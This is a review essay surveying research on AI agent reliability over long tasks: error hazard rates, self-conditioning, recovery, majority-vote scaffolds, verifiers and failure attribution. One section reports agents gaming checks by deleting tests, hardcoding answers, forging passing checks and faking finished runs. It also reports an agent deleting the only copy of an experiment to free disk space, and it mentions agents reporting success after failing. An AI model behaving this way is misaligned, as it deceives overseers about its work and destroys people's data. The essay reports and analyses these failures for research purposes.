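The human results are harder to interpret. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of tasks that take 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also warns that the data pool people of different abilities, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard. *TEC* (2026), a collection of records of people solving problems by trial and error, provides some direct evidence for the first explanation. People recovered from failed attempts 74.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the best language model tested. However, that model was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and long out of date.

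### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

We can't tell from METR's data which curve is right. In an analysis of its own method, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. The Weibull and most versions of the log-logistic did about equally well. Ord reports that the log-logistic fits slightly better, but he slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. In his comparison, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's.

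The slope matters as much as the choice of curve. With a slope of 0.66 instead of 1, the log-logistic also puts the two-hour agent's 99% horizon at about 7 seconds. A few surprising failures can change the slope a great deal. METR found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, which makes the fitted curve shallower. When METR counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its results had only improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

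High reliability also takes many tests to measure. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, so a perfect score on 100 tests can't rule out a 1% failure rate. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. For the two-hour agent, those tasks would have to take a person between a few seconds and two minutes. Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, which is another reason not to trust a smooth curve for very short tasks.

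One of the curves METR tried has a ceiling. It multiplies the log-logistic's predictions by 0.995, so an agent fails at least one attempt in 200 however short the task is. METR based this loosely on research into human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts. Under this curve, the two-hour agent has a 99% horizon of 36 seconds and no 99.9% horizon. The curve predicted the missing results about as well as the ordinary log-logistic, so the best public data on agents are compatible with both a 99.5% ceiling and no ceiling. The result isn't evidence that such a ceiling exists, because METR chose 0.995 instead of estimating it.

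*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks. Curves fitted to final results can't settle the question, because they contain no information about what goes wrong during a run.

### What happens after the first mistake

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant during a run, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

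The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. Over a run, a model's context grows longer and accumulates the model's own mistakes. To separate these two causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

When the history was free of errors, small models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Errors in the history lowered accuracy at turn 100, and a higher share of errors lowered it further. Larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because models learn in training to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

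Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer, didn't show the effect. When Qwen3 models ran in this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, which may weaken the model's tendency to continue the text in the most likely way. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn afresh.

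Evidence supports both. Deleting the earlier history reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) describes a test of reinforcement learning that used 193 partly worked solutions, each with one digit changed in its last step. After full training, a model reached the right answer on 43–53% of them, depending on the training run. A version altered only to write longer answers never exceeded 18%.

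Reasoning also lets a model do much more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that models could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered directly couldn't handle more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its accuracy per word would be about 99.99%. The task is artificial, but it shows how much a change in training can affect the error rate. Sinha and colleagues say their results describe current models, not inherent properties of transformers.

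Without such training, performance can degrade severely. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on four synthetic tasks. Average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. One task required the agent to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting each in turn. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with two or four links, but its success rate fell to 67% with eight and 27% with sixteen.

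Mittal concludes that success follows p^n, which fit the results better than two other simple curves in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. But DeepSeek-V3's success on the chain task falls faster than that. If its accuracy per link were constant, 67% success with eight links would imply 45% with sixteen. The models are also old (they include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku), so the results are weak evidence about agents at the end of 2026.

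Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied mistakes in 2,518 runs on more realistic work: fixing software, operating a computer through a terminal and analysing biological data. For the software and terminal runs, they labelled every step correct or incorrect. In software, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

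This clustering violates the assumption of independence, but it doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because a hard task produces many errors even if none leads to another. Rahman and colleagues therefore also had language models judge whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, which suggests that earlier mistakes cause a good part of the clustering.

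Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake. The successful runs differed from the failed ones mainly in the feedback the agent got. Software agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time, because they had no feedback showing whether a repair had worked. The same pattern appeared under all four scaffolds in the study.

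The software results are hard to reconcile with the assumption that agents cannot recover from errors. If each step carried a 3.0% risk of a fatal mistake, an agent would complete a run of average length (28 steps) only 43% of the time.

Estimates of agents' recovery rates vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found that agents recovered without help from 725 of 1,403 errors, often within a few steps. Many of these were slips such as typing into the wrong field. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) instead tested whether agents could recover from the states left by runs that had already failed. GPT-5.5 recovered from 21.7% of its own failed states and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%. Most of these failures came from wrong decisions that produced no error message, and the damage had spread by the time the agent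 noticed.

Noticing a problem is also not enough to fix it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that something flagged a deviation 31% of the time in the runs it examined, but no response ever removed the deviation's effects.

Recovery seems to be a separate skill from doing a task well the first time. In *Recovery-Bench*, GPT-5 did relatively poorly on fresh terminal tasks but much better when it took over from a failed attempt. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* found that further training on successful runs raised one model's success rate from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. By contrast, training on examples of recovery enabled a 35-billion-parameter model to rescue more of Kimi-K3's failed runs than Kimi-K3 itself did, although Kimi-K3 was far better at fresh tasks.

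### How the hazard can fall while errors increase

Hamilton found that the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer, which seems to conflict with the finding by Sinha, Mittal and their colleagues that errors become more common as a run goes on. Mittal describes the drop in per-step accuracy as a rising hazard rate.

But a hazard rate counts only runs that haven't failed yet, whereas accuracy per step is an average over all runs, including those that have already failed. Rahman and colleagues' figures for terminal work show the difference. If an agent has a 5.3% chance of error after every correct step and a 58.1% chance after every wrong one, the hazard rate for the first error stays at 5.3%. But the share of all runs that make an error at a given step climbs from 5.3% at the first step to about 11% by the sixth, because a growing share of runs made an error on the step before.

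Self-conditioning also has no effect on the chance of a flawless run, because it raises the error rate only in runs that already contain an error. It does make recovery less likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for the growth in errors. If each past error adds a fixed amount to the risk of another, the failure rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate with a clean history and c is the strength of the effect. With q at 1% and c at 0.02, the rate reaches 2.6% by step 50. The formula is a rough guide, and nobody has fitted it to data. By contrast, the decline that small models showed on long but error-free histories does raise the hazard rate itself.

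None of this explains why the hazard falls in METR's data. A likely reason is that some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 5% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The hazard within each group is constant, but if we start with 100 tasks, the average hazard falls over time because the hard tasks fail sooner and a growing share of those remaining are easy.

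| Hour | Easy tasks still on course | Hard tasks still on course | Average chance of failing in this hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 47.5 | 25 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 45.1 | 12.5 | 14.8% |
| 4 | 42.9 | 6.3 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 40.7 | 3.1 | 8.2% |

The average hazard rate falls because the hard tasks fail early and leave mostly easy ones, not because the agent is becoming more careful. The rate could even rise within each group of tasks while the average fell, if the hard tasks dropped out fast enough. Ord had warned of this effect when he first proposed the constant hazard rate.

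METR's results for GPT-5 show large differences between tasks close to its 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length had the same hazard, six attempts at a task in this range would all end the same way only 3% to 7% of the time. But GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of these tasks. Compounding slips can't explain that pattern. When GPT-5 never solves a task, it more likely lacks some ability or information the task requires.

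How much success falls as tasks get longer also depends on the type of work. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks in 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. On a scale that gives credit for partly finished work, software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 over the same range, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. One reason is that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Human time is therefore a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to make an error.

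Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than p^n, but their evidence is weak. In their example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks and 22.2% of tasks taking 30 minutes to two hours. They treat the longer tasks as four times as long, which predicts 33%. But the longer tasks take humans at least six times as long, and a factor of six predicts 19%, which is below the observed rate. The strongest models' success rates clearly fell more slowly than a constant hazard per minute would imply. DeepSeek V3 went from 92.9% on the shortest tasks to 79.8% on the longest, where a constant hazard would have left it at 17% or less.

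A mixture of easy and hard cases may also explain a discrepancy in Mittal's paper, which uses an average accuracy of 0.61 per step and the p^n formula to predict 42% success on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks. But 0.61^8 is 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. The published figures would make sense if Mittal had projected success separately for each model and task and then averaged the results, since the few combinations with nearly perfect accuracy would raise the average.

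An agent's overall horizon can hide two very different ones. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the combined 50% horizon is about three hours, but it is 13.5 hours for the easy tasks and one hour for the hard ones. At 99% reliability, the horizon is about 12 minutes for the easy tasks and 52 seconds for the hard ones.

### From an error rate to a limit on length

When an agent can recover from mistakes, its reliability on long tasks depends on how often it makes errors it never repairs. Miranda suggests replacing LeCun's formula with a model in which a run can repeatedly go off course and recover. In the simplest case, an agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and repairs nine out of ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%. The task length at which it has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693. A system can also catch errors by using checks outside the model.

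Errors compound only when later steps depend on earlier ones, as when a programmer debugs a complex system and each fix reveals a new problem. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a mistake in one doesn't affect the others.

Where errors do compound, a minimum error rate limits the length of task an agent can reliably complete. If no model or scaffold could ever get below one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps, no agent would have an even chance of completing a task of more than about 6,900 dependent steps. But p^n gives no reason to believe that such a minimum exists, or that it would be one error in 10,000 rather than one in 10 million. So far, the hazard rate has fallen with each generation of models. LeCun's argument would need separate evidence that this decline must stop, and at what level, to show that long tasks will remain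 impossible.

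## Can a scaffold be more reliable than the model inside it?

A scaffold can be more reliable than the model inside it if separate attempts rarely fail in the same way, or if something outside the model can check the results. Even if the model's own error rate stopped falling, the scaffold could run it several times, compare the answers and discard the bad ones. In November 2025, researchers used this approach to complete a task of more than a million steps without error, using a small model that gets roughly one step in a thousand wrong. The approach is much weaker when attempts share the same mistake and no reliable check can catch it.

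John von Neumann showed in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956) that a machine made of faulty parts can compute reliably if each part fails rarely enough. His method was to run several copies of each part and pass on the majority's answer. Suppose three copies each make an error 1% of the time, independently. The majority is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

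Majority voting only works if the copies' errors are mostly independent. If one error in ten has a cause that affects every copy, the majority will be wrong at least 0.1% of the time, however many copies there are. The system also needs a way to compare or check the answers. Von Neumann had to allow for failures in the parts that counted the votes, but a scaffold can count votes with ordinary code, which almost never miscounts.

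### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading models that try to write out the whole solution usually succeed with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

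The researchers' system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a procedure. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model returns its move and the resulting position, which the scaffold puts into the next prompt. Since no call includes the history of the run, earlier mistakes can't make the model more error-prone in the way Sinha and colleagues observed.

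The scaffold then treats any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format as suspect, discards it, and asks again. The researchers had noticed that the model's responses sometimes became confused and repetitive, and that about one in ten responses longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong.

Finally, the scaffold holds a vote. It keeps calling the model until one answer has k more votes than any other.

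To see how much voting helps, let p be the chance that a single vote is correct, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes agree. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer ahead by k. If it contains n wrong votes, it contains n + k correct ones, so its probability is p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Switching every vote produces a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer ahead by k, and its probability is p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k). The original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever n is. Those are therefore the odds that the correct answer wins, which makes its probability

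P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of a perfect run is the model's single-step accuracy raised to the power of the number of steps. The table shows this chance for a model that gets 99% of single steps right.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Expected wrong steps in 1,048,575 | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
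| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.011 | 99% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

Increasing k from 3 to 4 takes about a third more calls and raises the chance of a perfect run from 34% to 99%. Each further increase of 1 makes errors 99 times rarer, so the system can handle a task 99 times as long at the same reliability. The chance of success is still p^n, but the scaffold can raise p almost as far as the designer wants.

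The model in the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini, had an error rate on the order of 1 in 1,000 steps. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run with k = 3, and the actual run was perfect.

Splitting the task into single moves was essential, because votes on long sequences rarely agree. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, a model with 99% accuracy per step would cost 2.7 times as much to run with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000, for the same k.

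### What the million-step run assumed

The experiment depended on conditions that many tasks don't meet. The researchers gave the model a correct procedure, so they tested its ability to carry out a plan but not to make one. The steps were also similar enough that a single value of p described nearly all of them.

Errors were also nearly independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random steps, it got no step wrong both times. But the full run had exceptions, such as step 10,241, which took 18 rounds of voting because the model kept reading one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistaking the bottom disk for the top one. The sample responses include two different wrong answers that proposed the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently, so their votes were counted separately.

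Discarding badly formatted and overly long answers helped reduce the number of steps on which votes were wrong together. When the researchers repaired the badly formatted answers and kept the long ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than would be expected if their errors were independent.

Voting makes a model more reliable on steps it usually gets right but less reliable on steps it usually gets wrong, and one such wrong step can ruin a run. If the chance of a correct vote (p) fell to 0.4 on one step and all the wrong votes agreed, voting until one answer led by four votes (k = 4) would choose the correct answer only 16% of the time.

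Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle. Their result shows that a persistent error rate in the model doesn't by itself limit how long a task the system can complete, provided the task divides into small steps with answers that software can compare. They leave open how much important work divides this way. In a preliminary experiment, a version of the system that also used voting to decide how to split up the task reached 95% success at multiplying six-digit numbers, though that task also has exact answers.

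### When most of the votes are wrong

On harder problems, a model often gives the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 attempts by a small older model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%, and its accuracy stopped rising after about 64 attempts.

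Voting converges on the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, more votes make the system more likely to return it. The correct answer can be the most common one without being a majority if the wrong answers are scattered. This was the case for more than half of the problems that voting got right.

Bay and Yearick found that better models on easier problems had a smaller gap between their accuracy by voting and the share of problems where at least one attempt was right. On school mathematics, Llama-3-70B reached 97% by voting, and at least one of its attempts was right on nearly every problem.

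Using different models doesn't make votes independent either. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation of ρ, the panel gives about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters. Bay and Yearick cite a panel of nine different models used as judges, with a correlation of 0.39. By this formula, the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found the same problem among coding agents. Of the 500 real software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 26 were solved by none of the 175 systems that developers had submitted. If each system had even a 10% independent chance of solving a problem, all 175 would fail on it about once in 100 million times. Some of the 26 may have faulty tests, but the others need a capability or information that all the systems lacked, and voting can't supply either.

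*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) connects MAKER to the theory of error correction but excludes debate between agents from its model, because an agent's messages can be persuasive but wrong.

### Retrying until a check passes

A scaffold with a good check, such as a test suite, can retry until a result passes, so the model needs to be right only once. But most checks sometimes pass a wrong result, called a false positive, and each retry adds another chance of this happening.

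Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false positives put a limit on this method. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability p, and the check passes correct results with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. A result that passes is then correct with probability

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

More attempts make it likelier that something passes, but they don't change this share. Accuracy therefore levels off at this value.

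Stroebl and colleagues give figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. About 58% of the tasks were easy for the model, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% were hard, with a 13% chance. The benchmark's tests passed every correct program but also a quarter of the wrong ones. We can use these figures to calculate how reliable a scaffold is if it submits the first program that passes.

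| Attempts allowed | Submits a correct program | Submits a wrong program | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0% |

Nearly all the easy tasks produce a passing program within two attempts. Further attempts therefore go almost entirely to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the scaffold in this example should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the scaffold should allow only one attempt, and if it does ten times as much, it is better not to use the model at all. Stroebl and colleagues found in their experiments that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation was free.

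The 72% limit applies to this model with these tests. If the tests let through 2.5% of wrong programs instead of 25%, the same model could reach 94%. Engineers can improve tests in this way. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes an agent that searches for inputs on which candidate programs behave differently. The agent exposed an error in a program that had passed all of a benchmark's tests.

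The choice of verifier also matters when the scaffold scores several attempts and submits the best. In *SWE-World* (2026), a verifier that predicts the results of software tests raised an agent's success on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% with one attempt to 68.2% with eight. Using another verifier, the agent reached only 59.4% with eight attempts and stopped improving after about five.

A check can also do harm by rejecting good work. Iyengar found that adding an LLM verifier cut an agent's success rate on SWE-bench from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had only one attempt at each task.

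### Better models make less obvious mistakes

Checks that work for one generation of models may not work for the next. Iyengar measured the share of wrong HumanEval programs from each of 17 models that passed the original tests. The share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, the most capable one.

A fixed set of tests catches a smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes, but stronger models are still safer to use because they write far fewer wrong programs. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna-7B 10% of the time, about 3% of GPT-4o's passing programs would be wrong, compared with about 12% of Vicuna's. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues, who found that passing programs were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models.

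Language models that act as judges have a similar weakness. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six out of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so it brought no real benefit. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges agreed less on wrong answers, nine calls improved accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points.

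A model is especially poor at judging its own solutions to problems it can't solve. *TMAS* (2026) used the same small model to solve olympiad mathematics problems and to score the solutions. The model gave its attempts an average score of 0.854 on problems it never solved and 0.744 on problems it solved at least once. Chen and colleagues also report that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

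### Passing the check without doing the task

The formula for retries assumes that false positives happen by chance, but an agent can also find a way to pass a check without doing the work. For example, an agent that has to make a failing test pass could delete the test, or write code that returns the expected answer without computing it.

Even a low rate of cheating matters if a scaffold keeps retrying. Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in 40% of attempts and cheats successfully in 8%. About 83% of the results that pass (40 out of 48) will be genuine, however many attempts the scaffold allows. On a task the agent can't solve honestly, every result that passes will come from cheating.

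In the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, some agents wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, mostly on open-ended tasks without an automatic check that could expose the fake. In other runs, the agent passed but did damage along the way. One agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space, and the benchmark still counted the task as solved. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions in all, three-quarters of them irreversible. A keyword search would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

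### Finding the step where a run goes wrong

Checks on individual steps can catch problems that a check on the final result misses. To test how well models can check steps, Rahman and colleagues labeled the first mistake in each run. They counted a step as a mistake only if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong on the evidence it had at the time and that led away from any path to a solution. Two people labeled every run independently, and a third settled their disagreements. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was.

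Six leading models then tried to find the first mistake in the failed runs. On software tasks, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the exact step 26.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 7.2% of the time. On terminal tasks, the best result was 32.3%. The models often came close, and GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the mistake on about half of the software runs.

The models were better at judging whether a run had failed at all, but they made different kinds of errors. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, but 39% of the runs it flagged were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 raised somewhat fewer false alarms but caught only 32% of the failures. A scaffold would therefore let most failed runs through if it relied on Opus, and would waste time on correct ones if it relied on GPT-5.5.

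The researchers also trained their own verifier, Scout, which has only 4 billion parameters and judges each step of a run. It learned from 1,904 labelled runs, first by imitating written analyses and then by reinforcement learning. Since most steps are correct, a verifier could score well on average by approving everything. To prevent this, the reward on failed runs depended on the share of correct steps Scout approved multiplied by the share of wrong steps it caught, so that part of the reward was zero if Scout approved every step.

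Rahman and colleagues report that Scout finds first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models, including on biology tasks that were not in its training data. They then used Scout to choose the best of several runs at each task.

| Benchmark | One run | Best run according to Scout | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 81.8% | 90.2% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.6% | 78.0% | 10% |
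| BixBench (biology) | 50.1% | 53.2% | 6% |

Scout nearly halved the failures on terminal tasks, which also made up most of its training data. But the terminal benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the gain is seven or eight more solved tasks. On SWE-bench, the gain is smaller than it appears in the table, because the best single agent in the comparison already scored 76.8%. The paper is still a draft, with placeholders for some results.

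Choosing between finished runs is hard partly because good and bad runs can look alike. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined a model's scores for runs on 36 terminal tasks, each with both successful and failed runs. The median gap between scores was only 0.049.

The method also requires a separate copy of the environment for each run, so it doesn't suit irreversible work such as sending payments. For such work, a verifier has to catch the mistake before the action takes effect. Rahman and colleagues propose using Scout while a run is still in progress, but the gains they report come only from choosing between finished runs.

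### Exact checks and open-ended work

Some checks don't let wrong results through. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, and Stroebl and colleagues treat it as having no false positives. If f is zero in their formula, every result that passes is correct, however unreliable the model is. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only one of 1,000 attempts. If its attempts are independent, it has a 95% chance of finding one within 3,000 attempts. The failed attempts take time and money, but the checker rejects them all.

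Machine-checkable proofs can benefit software as well as mathematics. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Such proofs used to take experts years, and verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

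A proof guarantees only the property someone has written down. A program proven never to crash could still compute the wrong answer, and a proof that covers inputs up to a certain size guarantees nothing about larger ones. People still have to decide which properties matter and state them correctly, and no check would catch a mistake in either step.

Much of the work people want from agents cannot be checked exactly by a program. A person or a model has to judge whether a research plan is worth following or a report gives good advice. A scaffold can still check parts of such work exactly, such as whether the sums in a report add up.

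For everything else, reliability depends on the reviewers. Suppose half of an agent's reports are good, and a reviewer approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Then 82% of approved reports will be good, however many drafts the agent writes. If a second, equally accurate reviewer also had to approve each report, and the two reviewers' errors were independent, that share would rise to 95%. If the second reviewer always made the same mistakes as the first, the share would stay at 82%.

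## Which model failures end an agent's run, and what happens inside the model?

Studies of failed runs keep describing agents that invent things, lose track of instructions, repeat actions that didn't work and report success when they have failed. How often each of these behaviours ends a run is much less certain, because most counts depend on someone reading a transcript and naming a cause. Interpretability researchers have proposed an internal mechanism for each behaviour. For some of these mechanisms, there is good causal evidence in models that answer questions, but very little in agents.

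### Counting the causes

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues report the largest count of failures by cause. They ran GPT-5 and Claude 4 models more than 3,100 times on over 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A language model then read the failed runs and assigned causes from a list of seven.

Four of the seven causes arise during the run: misjudging the environment, misunderstanding the instruction, planning badly and building on earlier errors. These caused 72.5% of the failures. The other 27.5% came from memory limits, forgotten instructions and false assumptions, which the paper calls design-level risks. Planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks got longer. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, but testing that would require comparing the failures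 of weaker and stronger models.

These categories don't separate the model's failures from the scaffold's. "Memory limitation" means that the scaffold cut or shortened the text, so it never reached the model. "Catastrophic forgetting" is supposed to mean that the instruction was still in the context window and the model didn't follow it, but the paper's full definition also mentions limited context windows. The totals are also unclear, because the paper allows several causes per run, yet the two shares add up to exactly 100%.

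*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) found that execution was the main obstacle. The researchers gave agents 104 tasks on live websites, along with correct plans based on experts' annotations, so bad planning couldn't cause a failure. GPT-5 nano still completed only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. This is better evidence than labeling failures by cause, because the researchers removed a suspected cause and most of the failures remained. But all three models are small, and GPT-5 nano judged the results, including its own.

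*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also attributes more failures to execution than to planning. In the multi-agent systems it examined, about half of the failures came from agents that browse, edit code or otherwise act on the environment, and 18–29% came from agents that plan and coordinate.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures. It collects more than 60 named types of error and sorts them by judgement into six groups: tool use, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and flawed measurement, which is a problem with benchmarks rather than agents. The review doesn't pool the counts, so it can show that a problem recurs but not how common it is. Separate research teams arrived at similar categories, which the review describes as reassuring. That agreement is weaker support for the categories than it seems, because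 teams that all rely on reading transcripts can all make the same mistake.

### Can readers identify the cause of a failure?

Wang and colleagues checked their labels on 40 failed runs. Two experts agreed moderately well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61), and the language model agreed more closely with one person (0.84). These figures measure consistency and don't show whether the labels identify the right cause of each failure.

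Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested labels by experiment. They restarted a coding agent from many points in its own failed runs and counted how often it went on to succeed. Suppose it succeeds in 12 of 16 restarts from just before a certain step, but in only 4 of 16 from just after it. That step cut the agent's chance of success from 75% to 25%, however reasonable it looks in the transcript. If V(h_t) is the chance of success after step t, the loss at that step is

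Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

Over a failed run, the losses add up to the chance of success the agent had at the start.

Four leading models then labelled the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs, using the same instructions as Rahman and colleagues. At 66% of the labelled steps, the agent's chance of success didn't fall. The models picked the step where it fell most in only 7 of 188 answers. The two newest models also found mistakes in eight out of ten successful runs. A human annotator did somewhat better, but five of the ten human labels the researchers tested also marked steps where the chance of success didn't fall.

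Some of those labels may still mark real mistakes, because an error that the agent usually repairs barely lowers its chance of success. Small losses are also hard to detect. If a step lowered the chance of success from 50% to 40%, 16 restarts on each side of it would show no drop about a third of the time. The study also covers only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, so it doesn't show why an agent never solves a task. Still, the measured losses were more useful than the labels. Restarting the agent at the point chosen from the measured losses raised its expected success from 44% to 57%, whereas restarting at a judge's label lowered it slightly.

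Failure labels are more reliable when they are less specific. When an AI assistant and an author relabelled failures for *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), their labels agreed only weakly with the originals on the exact cause (kappa of 0.33). But in 51 of the 63 cases where they could determine a cause, the old and new labels implied the same kind of repair.

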